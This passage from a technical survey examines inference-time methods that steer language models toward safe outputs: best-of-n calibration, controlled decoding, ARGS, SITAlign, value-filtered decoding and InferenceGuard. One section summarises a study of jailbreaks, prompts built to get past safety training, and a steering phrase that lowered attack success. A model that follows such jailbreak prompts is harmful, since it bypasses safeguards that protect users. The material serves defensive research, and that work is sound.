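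They also calibrated $\lambda$ for a series of limits on Llama-3.2-3B, with these results:

| Limit $\tau$ | Calibrated $\lambda$ | Average cost of best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

The average cost stays within every feasible limit and close to it, but the multiplier is somewhat larger than necessary. At $\tau = -3.5$ the calibration gives 0.066, although best-of-20 already has an average cost of −3.503 with no penalty. At $\tau = -4$ it gives 0.605, while interpolating between the rows suggests that about 0.42 would have been enough. Using the 97.5th percentile may explain this margin. The calibrated $\lambda$ is therefore near the exact boundary that the theory describes, but on the safe side of it, which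 is a good result in practice.

The last rows show that sampling from the reference policy leaves little room to lower the average cost further. Going from −4.38 to −4.52 requires ten times the penalty, and no multiplier reaches −5. The team set the limit at $\tau = -4$ for Llama and $\tau = 0.8$ for Qwen because the two models started from very different average costs. They trained the cost model only on comparisons, without safety labels, so its zero point does not mark the border between safe and unsafe responses. Meeting $\tau = -4$ therefore shows that the calibration works, but gives little information about how many responses are harmful.

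$\lambda$ had less effect on ratings from a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini. It rated responses to 1,024 prompts from 1 to 10, and the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of best-of-20 barely changed between no penalty, the calibrated penalty and a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues note that the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models they used as evaluators), and conclude that GPT-4o-mini was rating general quality on both scales. That is plausible, but the flat ratings would also fit a cost model that responds to differences that matter little to an outside reader, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

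### Is the multiplier exact for best-of-n?

Chittepu and colleagues derive the exact link between $\lambda$ and the cost limit for the tilted policy $\pi_\lambda$, and claim that it also holds for best-of-n. But best-of-n is a different policy, as a small example can show.

Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to a harmful response with reward 2 and cost 1 and a harmless one with reward 1 and cost −1. With $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, the tilted policy's average cost equals the limit when the two net scores are equal, $2 - \lambda = 1 + \lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 0.4$ the scores are 1.6 and 1.4, so the tilted policy slightly favours the harmful response and its average cost is 0.10. Best-of-2 returns the harmful response whenever at least one of the two draws is harmful, which happens three times in four, so its average cost is 0.50. At $\lambda = 0.6$ the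 average costs are −0.10 for the tilted policy and −0.50 for best-of-2. As $\lambda$ passes 0.5, the tilted policy's average cost falls smoothly through zero, but that of best-of-2 jumps from 0.50 to −0.50, and at 0.5 it depends on how the decoder breaks ties.

The calibrated value can violate the cost limit when the probabilities are unequal. Suppose the harmful response has probability 0.8 and the harmless one 0.2. The tilted policy now needs $\lambda \approx 1.19$ for an average cost of zero. At that $\lambda$ the harmless response has the higher score, so best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the draws. With $n = 2$ it appears 36% of the time, and the average cost is 0.28, over the limit. With $n = 20$ it almost always appears, and the average cost is −0.98, far below what the limit requires. The same $\lambda$ can therefore violate the limit or overcorrect, because its formula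 does not include $n$.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also concludes that, for a fixed $n$, best-of-n is not guaranteed in general to come close to the tilted policy. Chittepu and colleagues recommend drawing at least as many responses in deployment as in calibration, because a smaller $n$ doesn't move as far from the reference policy as the calibration assumed. This precaution would be unnecessary if the correspondence were exact, since $n$ would then not matter.

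The experiment still ended close to the boundary, probably because averaging over many prompts smooths out the jumps and because calibration and deployment both used 20 responses. Soft best-of-n with the score $r - \lambda c$ and the same $\beta$ is the natural choice for a developer who wants the theory to apply more directly. In the unequal example with $n = 20$, its average cost is about 0.05, close to the intended zero.

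A developer could also keep ordinary best-of-n and calibrate $\lambda$ on it directly. For a fixed set of candidates, raising $\lambda$ never makes the decoder switch to a higher-cost response, so the average cost of the selected responses also falls or stays level, and binary search still works. The 40,000 responses that LARA already draws and scores would suffice for best-of-20. This would still limit only the average cost over prompts, so a developer who needs every response to pass the cost test would have to add the filter and accept some abstentions.

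## Guiding generation token by token

Best-of-n samples every candidate from the unmodified reference policy, whereas a token-level decoder adjusts the next-token probabilities at every step. The hard part is predicting the final reward and cost from a partial response, because both are defined for finished responses.

### The exact rule

Write $h$ for the prompt plus the response so far, $hz$ for the same text with token $z$ added, and $s = r - \lambda c$ for the net score. Adding up the probabilities under the tilted policy $\pi_\lambda$ over all complete responses that begin with $hz$ gives its next-token rule:

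$$\pi_\lambda(z \mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid h)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s/\beta} \mid hz\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s/\beta} \mid h\big]}$$

Both averages run over every way the reference policy might finish the response. A token gains probability if the responses it leads to score better on average, on this exponential scale, than those possible before it was added.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, each average covers about $10^{450}$ possible continuations, far too many to sum exactly. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the number of terms in these sums grows exponentially with the length of the response. Sampling a few continuations gives an estimate, but the decoder would need fresh samples for every candidate token at every position.

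A prefix value model avoids the sampling by predicting the plain average $V(h) = \mathbb{E}[s \mid h]$ instead. Because averages are linear, a developer can train one model $V_r$ for reward and another $V_c$ for cost, combine them as $V_r - \lambda V_c$, and change $\lambda$ without retraining either.

Replacing the exact rule with plain averages changes how the decoder weights tokens. Suppose one token always leads to a net score of 1, and another leads to 3 or −1 with equal chance. Both average 1, so a decoder using plain averages treats them alike. With $\beta = 1$, the exact rule favours the uncertain token by a factor of almost four, because it is based on the assumption that later steering will usually reach the good ending.

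### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, built the best-known method of this kind. Their decoder draws each token from

$$\pi(z \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid h)\, e^{V(hz)/\beta}.$$

They prove that this is the best policy for a one-token problem: maximise the average value after the next token, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence for that token, on the assumption that the reference policy writes everything afterwards. (They write $\lambda$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.)

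They describe two ways to train the value model, which they call a prefix scorer:

- In CD-FUDGE, the reference policy writes a complete response, the reward model scores it, and the value model learns to predict that score from every prefix of the response. A 100-token response with reward 2 gives 100 training examples, all with the target 2. Other responses that start in a similar way have other rewards, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average.
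- In CD-Q, the target for a prefix is the model's own prediction one token later, averaged over next tokens with the reference policy's probabilities. Only a finished response uses the actual reward. The training text can come from anywhere, but training needs the reference policy's next-token probabilities.

CD-FUDGE relies on a single random ending for each example, so its targets are noisy. To check the predictions exactly, Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, and they found that CD-FUDGE's were much noisier than CD-Q's.

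Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder for both value models to predict. On complete responses from a public preference dataset, the reward model agreed with annotators 71% of the time and the two value models 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because these responses were complete, the value models didn't have to predict how they would continue, so their accuracy on partial responses is presumably lower. Token-by-token steering with these models did little to improve the responses.

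Steering in blocks worked better than steering one token at a time. The reference policy samples $n$ candidates for the next $M$ tokens, the decoder keeps the candidate with the highest predicted value, and the process repeats until the response ends. A likely reason is that 32 tokens change the expected outcome more than one token does, so the differences between candidates are larger relative to the prediction error. Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks generally gave a worse tradeoff between quality and KL divergence.

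For a response of $L$ tokens, the divergence from the reference policy is at most

$$\Big(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\Big)\Big\lceil \frac{L}{M} \Big\rceil,$$

which is the best-of-n bound multiplied by the number of blocks. With $L = 128$, $M = 32$ and $n = 4$ the bound is 2.55, slightly more than the 2.50 for ordinary best-of-32, yet the model writes only an eighth as many tokens. In the length experiment, six candidates per block achieved about what best-of-n did with 50.

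In principle, a value model fits only one reference policy, since it predicts how that policy will finish the response. Rashid and colleagues consider this a drawback, because each new language model would need a new value model. Mudgal and colleagues attached a value model to larger models from the same family, and without retraining it worked about as well as best-of-n. That result doesn't show how well it would work with an unrelated model.

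### ARGS and the problem with scoring fragments

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, do without a value model. Their decoder applies an ordinary reward model, trained on complete responses, to the unfinished text:

1. Take the $k$ most probable next tokens under the reference policy.
2. Add each one to the text so far and compute $r(hz)$.
3. Give each token the score $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid h) + w\, r(hz)$.
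4. Append the token with the highest score, or draw one at random with probabilities that rise with the score.

The random version is controlled decoding with $r(hz)$ in place of $V(hz)$ and $w$ in place of $1/\beta$, restricted to $k$ tokens.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on LLaMA-7B with $k = 10$ and $w = 1.5$ and report a 19.56% higher average reward than greedy decoding. This percentage means little, because the reward model that steered the decoder also scored the results, and because the score has no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where zero is set. In a GPT-4 evaluation, which is better evidence, the ARGS response won or tied on 64.33% of 300 prompts. The average reward rose with $w$ up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a large weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole response.

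Rashid and colleagues give a deeper reason to distrust these scores. They prove that a reward model can fit the Bradley-Terry loss perfectly while giving any value to a prefix, because the loss involves only complete responses. In their example, a reward model returns zero for every unfinished text and the correct reward for every finished one. An ARGS decoder using it would follow the reference policy exactly until the last token. Real reward models are unlikely to be so extreme, since ARGS does improve responses somewhat. But nothing in the training of reward or cost models makes the score of a partial response predict how the response will end.

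Their remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes. If annotators preferred one response to another, the first 20 tokens of the preferred response count as preferred to the first 20 tokens of the other, and likewise at other lengths. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that a response with the first beginning beats one with the second. At each position, the resulting decoder corresponds to a ratio of two different optimal policies, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes a token shorter, so it still doesn't follow $\pi_\lambda$.

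How much PARGS improves on ARGS depends on the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, PARGS had an average reward of 2.36 and ARGS 1.57, with standard errors of about 0.2. For dialogue, the averages were −0.88 and −0.97 with similar errors, so there was no clear difference, and a greedy version of PARGS only equalled ARGS. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the standard quality score from 31.7 to 29.4 and greedy PARGS raised it to 33.2, but the uncertainty on each score was around 3.5.

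Researchers still use the older methods as baselines. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses greedy ARGS with 25 candidate tokens as its token-level baseline. Researchers have also compared value-filtered decoding, described below, with both ARGS and controlled decoding.

### A limit on the average cost of each token

A decoder that uses $V_r - \lambda V_c$ needs a value for $\lambda$. LARA sets one multiplier for all prompts. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which computes a new one at every token. The name refers to satisficing, economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking the best on a main goal while accepting anything good enough on the others. In the notation used here, with a single limit, SITAlign solves

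$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_z \pi(z \mid h) V_r(hz) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_z \pi(z \mid h) V_c(hz) \le \tau.$$

This is the constrained objective from the background section, applied to one token, and its solution has the familiar form:

$$\pi(z \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid h)\exp\!\Big(\frac{V_r(hz) - \lambda_t V_c(hz)}{\beta}\Big).$$

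For each of ten candidate tokens, SITAlign samples completions from a baseline language model and averages their scores, instead of using a trained value model.

Searching for the right $\lambda_t$ at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation around $\lambda_t = 0$. Applied to the dual function of the previous section, this gives

$$\lambda_t \approx \max\!\Big(0,\ \beta\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[V_c] - \tau}{\mathrm{Var}_0(V_c)}\Big),$$

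where the mean and variance are those of the policy that considers reward alone. The multiplier is zero if the average cost already meets the limit, and otherwise grows with the excess.

The published formula differs from this one because its derivation expands the normalising constant $Z$, whereas the dual contains $\beta \log Z$. The derivation therefore loses the logarithm and a factor of $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the published formula uses the mean square of the values instead of their variance. The mean square is never smaller than the variance, so the multiplier tends to come out too low. Adding the same constant to every score and to the threshold also changes the multiplier, though it should not.

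To choose a threshold, the researchers scored responses from Zephyr-7B with a harmlessness reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. They settled on −12 because GPT-4 judged that over 90% of responses scoring above −12 were harmless. This threshold still allows for several harmful responses in a hundred.

SITAlign was then compared with multi-objective decoding, which maximises a weighted sum of rewards. Each method was scored by the share of prompts on which GPT-4 rated its response at least as highly as the baseline model's. On questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, SITAlign's share for helpfulness was 22.3% higher, while its share for harmlessness met the required 50%. When the requirement applied to humour instead of harmlessness, the gain was about 10%. The harmlessness requirement is lenient, since a method can meet it while being less harmless than the baseline on half of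 the prompts. Multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness, so part of the gap in helpfulness may reflect a different balance between the two goals.

The theory behind SITAlign bounds the loss in the Lagrangian, the combined expression for reward, divergence and constraints, but not how far the policy can exceed its limits. The bound for the approximate multipliers would hold even for a poor guess of permitted size, because its proof replaces the error in the multipliers with the largest size they can have. The bound on KL divergence contains the term $T/\beta$ in the main text but $1/(\beta T)$ in the appendix, where $T$ is the number of tokens. For a 128-token response, these terms differ by a factor of over 16,000.

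### Removing tokens

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) puts the limit on each token instead of the average. If the cost is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, $V_c$ is the probability that the finished response will be unsafe, and $v = 1 - V_c$ is its predicted safety. The decoder may use only tokens with $v(hz) \ge \kappa$, where the cutoff is $\kappa = 1 - \tau$.

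Many next-token distributions obey this rule, and Einbinder and colleagues look for the one closest to the reference policy. Let $Z$ now be the probability that the reference policy gives to the passing tokens, and let $\pi_\kappa$ be the policy that drops the failing tokens and divides the other probabilities by $Z$. For any distribution $q$ over the passing tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\kappa) + \log\frac{1}{Z}.$$

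The first term on the right is zero only when $q = \pi_\kappa$, so $\pi_\kappa$ is the solution. Passing tokens keep the same relative probabilities. The method has no reward model and relies on staying near the reference policy to preserve helpfulness.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that, when the values are exact and some token always passes, filtering never lowers the chance of a safe response to any prompt. Every prefix the decoder reaches then has at least a $\kappa$ chance of ending safely. Their definitions also imply that, with exact values, the filter would make every response safe, and $\kappa$ would determine only how early it starts rejecting tokens. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, so a prefix at or above the cutoff always has a next token at or above it, and the decoder can run out of passing tokens only at the start. A finished response has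 a value of exactly 1 or 0, so one that passes any positive cutoff is safe.

They also bound how often the filter disturbs responses that would have been safe anyway. Let $\bar p$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that are safe. Among these safe responses, the share with at least one token below the cutoff is at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}.$$

(They write the second factor as an average over prompts, which simplifies to this ratio.) Their proof uses martingales, but a counting argument gives the same result. When a response first falls below the cutoff, its chance of ending safely is less than $\kappa$. The responses that fall below therefore include fewer than $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ safe ones for each unsafe one, and the number of unsafe ones is at most the total number of unsafe responses. If 84% of responses are safe, a cutoff of 0.5 disturbs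 at most 19% of the safe responses, and a cutoff of 0.8 disturbs at most 76%. At a cutoff of 0.84, the bound reaches 100% and becomes useless.

This bound no longer holds when the value model is learned, so Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control to adjust the cutoff on held-out safe responses. This statistical procedure keeps an error rate below a chosen target on new data of the same kind. The measured rate of unnecessary intervention stayed close to the target.

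The experiments used a small network trained to predict safety from the language model's internal activations, and the filter and every competing method received the same predictions. ARGS therefore had proper prefix values and avoided the flaw that Rashid and colleagues identified. Across three moderately sized language models and three datasets, the filter's responses were more similar to the unsteered responses than the competitors' were at the same level of safety. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as theirs and sometimes better. Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the training data and judged the final responses, so the evaluation would miss any kind of harm that this model overlooks.

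### One step with four tokens

Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and the reference policy has four possible first tokens. "Use" often leads to break-in instructions, while "Call" usually leads to a suggestion to call a locksmith. The table compares a cutoff of 0.5 with smooth reweighting, which multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda v}$. All four tokens have the same predicted reward, $\beta = 1$, and $\lambda = 3.5$ makes the average predicted safety about the same under both rules.

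| Token | Reference probability | Predicted safety $v$ | With cutoff 0.5 | With smooth reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| "First" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| "Call" | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average $v$ | 0.51 | | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The filter rules out "Use" and keeps "First" twice as likely as "Call". Smooth reweighting still picks "Use" about one time in six, and it triples the probability of "Sorry", the start of a refusal. But its KL divergence from the reference policy is lower, at 0.37 compared with 0.69, because exponential reweighting minimises KL divergence for a given average predicted safety. The filter stays closer to the reference policy at steps where every token passes, because it changes nothing there, whereas a fixed $\lambda$ of 3.5 still raises the probability of a token with predicted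 safety 0.99 by 37% relative to one with 0.90.

SITAlign also leaves harmless steps unchanged, because its multiplier drops to zero there, but its limit applies to the average predicted safety. If that average must be at least 0.5, the reference policy already meets the limit with 0.51, so "Use" keeps its 50% probability. With a limit of 0.7, the correct multiplier is about 3.0. The quadratic approximation gives 3.3, which is slightly too strict. The printed formula, applied to this one constraint, gives 0.59, which raises the average only to 0.55.

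A limit on average cost, even if it holds at every token, guarantees only the average cost for the prompt. Einbinder and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds when the values are exact.

### When no token passes

Checking the whole vocabulary at each step would be slow, so the actual filter draws a batch of candidate tokens and accepts the first that passes. In the example, the tokens that pass hold half of the probability, so all ten draws would fail about once in a thousand times. If the cutoff were 0.92, only "Sorry" would pass, and ten draws would miss it 60% of the time.

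When a whole batch fails, the decoder continues with the candidate that has the highest predicted safety. With a cutoff of 0.92, that would often be "Call", which does little damage. But if the four values were 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10, the decoder would still choose a token, one with at most a 10% chance of ending well. The fallback therefore gives up the guarantee on the prompts where it matters most. Abstaining would preserve the guarantee but lead to more refusals.

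Such prompts do occur. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested models that reason about images and text on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They sampled up to 20 versions of the next reasoning step and kept the safest. In all three models they tested this way, even the safest version stayed below their threshold, because the model gave safe continuations almost no probability.

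Their solution changes what the model is likely to write. When a reasoning step fails the safety check, the decoder inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and samples again. Two samples could then be enough to reach the threshold. On one set of jailbreaks, the attack success rate for R1-Onevision fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. Steering only the first one to three steps was usually enough. They chose the phrase using samples from the same four benchmarks they tested on, so it may work less well against unfamiliar attacks.

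### When the predicted values are wrong

Small errors in predicted safety don't affect the filter, but larger ones can change its output sharply. In the four-token example, every value is at least 0.1 away from the cutoff, so errors of 0.05 change nothing under the filter, while under smooth reweighting they can shift up to 9% of the probability between tokens. Errors of 0.15 can affect the filter more than smooth reweighting. The predicted safety of "First" could then be 0.45, and the filter would remove it and shift 60% of the probability, compared with at most 26% under smooth reweighting. Overestimating a token's safety is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the predicted safety of "Use" is 0.52 instead of 0.30, its probability rises from zero back to 50% under the filter, but only from 16% to 30% under smooth reweighting.

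Einbinder and colleagues derive worst-case formulas that show the same pattern, and they claim only that the filter is more robust when most values lie far from the cutoff. A further theorem covers errors that push every value towards the cutoff. In that case, the filter does better if it picks truly failing tokens less often than the smooth rule does, a condition that comes close to assuming the conclusion.

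They also added random noise to the predictions and measured the share of harmless responses. The largest noise had twice the standard deviation of the predictions themselves:

| Dataset | Unsteered | Filter, no noise | Filter, largest noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, largest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
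| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.870 |

The filter gave safer responses than controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 comparisons across all noise levels. But it was safer to begin with, and on two of the three datasets noise reduced its safety more than it reduced that of controlled decoding. Standard errors are about 0.02, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The settings also favoured the filter. Controlled decoding ran at $\lambda = 0.2$, the mildest strength in the study, which can raise one token's probability relative to another's by at most 22%. The filter's cutoffs came from targets that let it disturb 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses on the three datasets, in the order of the table. A method meant to avoid unnecessary intervention would normally use a much lower target.

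## Searching with a running safety budget

A token-level filter has to predict how safe the finished response will be. If the cost model can score unfinished text, a decoder can keep a running total instead. It starts with the threshold $\tau$ as its budget, subtracts the cost of each new piece of text, and rejects any piece that would use up the remaining budget.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) wanted limits that hold with probability one, because a plane should land safely every time and not just on average. They added the remaining budget to the state, the information a policy uses to choose its next action, and changed the objective to penalize overspending. This removes the separate constraint, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on the resulting problem.

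Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to frozen language models in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, using a decoder called InferenceGuard. The first version, whose title lacked the word "On", appeared in February 2025, and the journal version in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026. The results below come from the June 2025 revision unless the text names the first version.

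### The remaining budget

InferenceGuard treats writing a response as a series of decisions. At each step, the state consists of the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget $z$. If step $t$ costs $c_t$, the limit applies to the discounted total, $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le \tau$, where a $\gamma$ slightly below one makes later costs count for a little less. The budget starts at $z_0 = \tau$ and changes after each step:

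$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for the discount, because later costs count for less and the same budget covers more of them. With Ji and colleagues' value of 0.999, a cost at the 128th token counts 88% as much as one at the first, so discounting makes little difference.

The decoder then replaces the reward with a score that depends on whether any budget is left:

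$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } z > 0 \\ -M & \text{if } z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is larger than any possible difference in reward. (Ji and colleagues write everything as costs to minimise and call this penalty $n$.) The multiplier $\lambda$ needs careful calibration, but any sufficiently large $M$ gives the same ranking. As with the filter and the hinge penalty, responses within the budget gain nothing from being safer than necessary. Ji and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an optimal policy for the version with an infinite penalty stays within the budget with probability one. The next section examines that theorem.

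Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. The first two blocks of text cost 3 and 4, which leaves 3. The decoder now has three candidates for the third block:

| Candidate | Cost | Remaining budget | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Q | 5 | −2 | 4.0 | $-M$ |
| R | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Q has the highest reward, but the decoder discards it because it would exceed the budget. P is the best of the rest and leaves a budget of 1. Q would have been acceptable as an opening block, because its cost of 5 is well within the full budget of 10. Under a fixed limit on each block, Q would be accepted or rejected regardless of what the earlier blocks had cost. If the limit were 4 per block, three blocks costing 4 each would all pass, although their total of 12 exceeds the budget.

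The example also shows a weakness of choosing blocks without looking ahead. If every possible fourth block has a cost of at least 1.5, R can still be finished within the budget but P cannot. A decoder can guard against this by keeping several partial responses or by predicting whether the budget will last.

The method assumes that no step has a negative cost, so a budget that has run out cannot recover, and checking the total at the end is the same as checking it at every step. Ji and colleagues consider this assumption natural because harmful text incurs a penalty. But cost models trained as in Safe RLHF give harmless text scores below zero, and many of the average costs in the first version are negative. A harmless block with a cost of −6 would raise the budget in the example from 3 to 9, and the decoder could then accept a block with a cost of 8. Harmless text would offset harmful text,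 as it does under a limit on average cost. Setting negative step costs to zero would prevent this.

### The search

InferenceGuard builds on blockwise controlled decoding, but it keeps many partial responses at each step instead of one. This is a form of beam search, and each partial response is called a beam. With the settings of the main experiments, the decoder works as follows:

1. Sample $n = 128$ blocks of 32 tokens from the reference policy. In the first round they continue the prompt, and later they continue the surviving beams.
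2. Update the budget of each beam and compute its score.
3. If every beam fails, make the tokens in the failed blocks very unlikely and sample once more.
4. Keep the 32 beams with the highest scores.
5. Repeat until the responses reach 128 tokens, which takes four rounds, and return the one with the highest score.

The decoder accepts the second batch in step 3 even if every candidate in it fails. It has no abstention step, so it can return a response that exceeds the budget when all the final candidates do.

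Ji and colleagues describe three ways to score a beam in step 2. If the cost model can handle unfinished text, the decoder queries it directly, updates $z$, and uses the reward model's score for the partial response when $z$ is positive. Rashid and colleagues' objection to ARGS also applies here.

If costs are available only for complete responses, the decoder can't subtract anything from $z$ until the response ends, so it relies on a prefix value model, which Ji and colleagues call a critic. A third scoring rule rejects a beam if either the measured budget or the critic's forecast fails the safety check. It scores the remaining beams by adding the critic's predicted reward, with an adjustable weight, to the reward model's score.

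### The critic

The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, compared with seven billion in the models it guides. Its inputs are the number $z$ and the language model's internal activations (the final hidden states and the stored attention data for earlier tokens), which the language model has to compute anyway.

The critic predicts two quantities: the probability that some budget will be left when the response ends, and the discounted final reward. During the search, the decoder scores a beam by its predicted reward if the predicted probability exceeds 0.5, and gives it a score of $-M$ otherwise. At the final step, the decoder uses the actual budget and reward instead of the predictions.

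To train the critic, Ji and colleagues sampled five responses to each training prompt from the unmodified language model and scored them with the reward and cost models. As in CD-FUDGE, the critic learned to predict these final results from every position in a response. Ji and colleagues preferred this to CD-Q-style training because it keeps reward and safety as separate targets. A single combined target would include the penalty $M$, so changing $M$ would require retraining the critic.

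The forecasts describe what the reference policy would do without steering. A beam therefore passes only if the unsteered model would finish within the budget more than half the time, even though the search will continue to reject high-cost blocks. This test is strict for a model that usually exceeds the budget, which probably explains why adding the critic made responses safer but lowered their reward.

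Because the critic receives $z$ as an input, one critic could in principle serve several budgets. Sootla and colleagues list this ability to generalise across constraints as an advantage of state augmentation. Ji and colleagues trained their critic with a starting budget of 10, so its training data included smaller values of $z$ partway through responses but hardly any larger ones. The critic should therefore extend more reliably to a tighter budget than to a looser one.

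### When every block fails

A better selection rule doesn't help if the reference policy keeps producing the same kind of harmful text, so InferenceGuard changes what the model can write. When every block in a batch fails, the decoder records which tokens appeared at each position. It then subtracts a large number from the model's scores (logits) for those tokens at those positions, and samples again. If the failed blocks all began with "You", "To" or "By", no block in the next batch can begin with any of these.

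The rule is crude because it bans every word in the 128 failed blocks, harmful or not, at the position where it occurred. The retry must then use words to which the model assigns low probability, which may be why some of the safe answers read oddly. In the first version's samples, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers, and InferenceGuard with the critic declines because "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". The variant without the critic refuses the same request in ordinary English.

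Ji and colleagues, citing Mudgal and colleagues, claim that sampling in blocks keeps the KL divergence from the reference policy small. But at these settings, the bound on that divergence is 15.4 for a decoder that keeps only the best of 128 blocks in each of four rounds, compared with 3.9 for best-of-128. InferenceGuard keeps 32 beams, so its divergence may well be lower. However, the bound assumes that every block comes from the reference policy, which is no longer true once the decoder starts banning tokens.

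### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

The main experiments used Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with best-of-n, ordinary beam search, ARGS and RE-Control, which uses a small value network to adjust the language model's internal activations during generation. They tested a version of each comparison method that subtracts $\lambda c$ from the reward, with $\lambda = 5$, and also tested versions of best-of-n and beam search that use the budget.

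The "safety rate" is the share of responses whose accumulated cost is at most 10. It doesn't measure how many responses people would consider safe, and the cost model that guided the search also computed it. The results with 128 samples were:

| Method | Alpaca reward | Alpaca safety rate | Beaver reward | Beaver safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.15 | 29.47% | 5.83 | 75.89% |
| RE-Control, penalty | 6.19 | 29.7% | 5.91 | 75.9% |
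| ARGS, penalty | 3.21 | 75.8% | 2.26 | 81% |
| ARGS, cost only | 0.19 | 81.6% | 0.01 | 98.4% |
| Best-of-n, penalty | 5.31 | 49.37% | 6.58 | 85.7% |
| Best-of-n, budget | 7.22 | 58.57% | 9.05 | 97.21% |
| Beam search, penalty | 6.58 | 50.19% | 8.63 | 87.35% |
| Beam search, budget | 8.29 | 58.89% | 10.31 | 97.36% |
| InferenceGuard, direct costs | 7.08 | 88.14% | 10.26 | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard, critic | 6.50 | 94.46% | 10.27 | 100% |

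InferenceGuard with the critic had the highest safety rate on both models. On Beaver, its reward was within 0.04 of the best. On Alpaca, its reward was 1.79 points lower than that of budget-aware beam search, but still slightly above the unsteered model's.

The first version reported a safety rate of 91.04% and a reward of 6.81 for the critic on Alpaca, so the revision improved safety by about three points and reduced reward by 0.31. The figures for Beaver didn't change. Because the final step uses the actual budget, the 5.5% of Alpaca responses still counted as unsafe come mostly from prompts for which the search ended with no candidate within the budget. A decoder that abstained on those prompts would have a safety rate close to 100%, but would leave about one prompt in 18 unanswered.

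### Why token-by-token methods gained nothing

Ji and colleagues also considered adding the budget to ARGS and RE-Control, but found it ineffective and left it out of the comparison. These methods generate a single response without backtracking. While $z$ is positive, it has no effect on the score, so the decoder chooses tokens exactly as it would without a budget. Once $z$ reaches zero, every continuation scores $-M$, so the decoder can't use the score to choose between them.

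A token-level decoder could check each candidate token against the budget before adding it, but one token usually changes the accumulated cost very little. By the time a token exhausts the budget, the harmful sentence is mostly written, and the alternative tokens are likely to exhaust the budget too. Value-filtered decoding avoids this problem by using a forecast from the start, and beam search and best-of-n avoid it by keeping other candidates to fall back on.

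ARGS with a penalty reached a higher safety rate on Alpaca than the penalised versions of best-of-n and beam search, but its reward was low, which Ji and colleagues attribute to very short responses. A budget for the whole response favours brevity because unwritten text adds no safety cost.

### What best-of-n and beam search gained

Budget-aware best-of-n works like the constrained best-of-n described earlier, but uses the accumulated cost instead of a single score for the finished response. On Alpaca, it had a safety rate of 58.57% and a reward of 7.22, compared with 49.37% and 5.31 for the penalised version. The higher reward fits Ji and colleagues' description of the penalised methods as too cautious with answers that are already safe.

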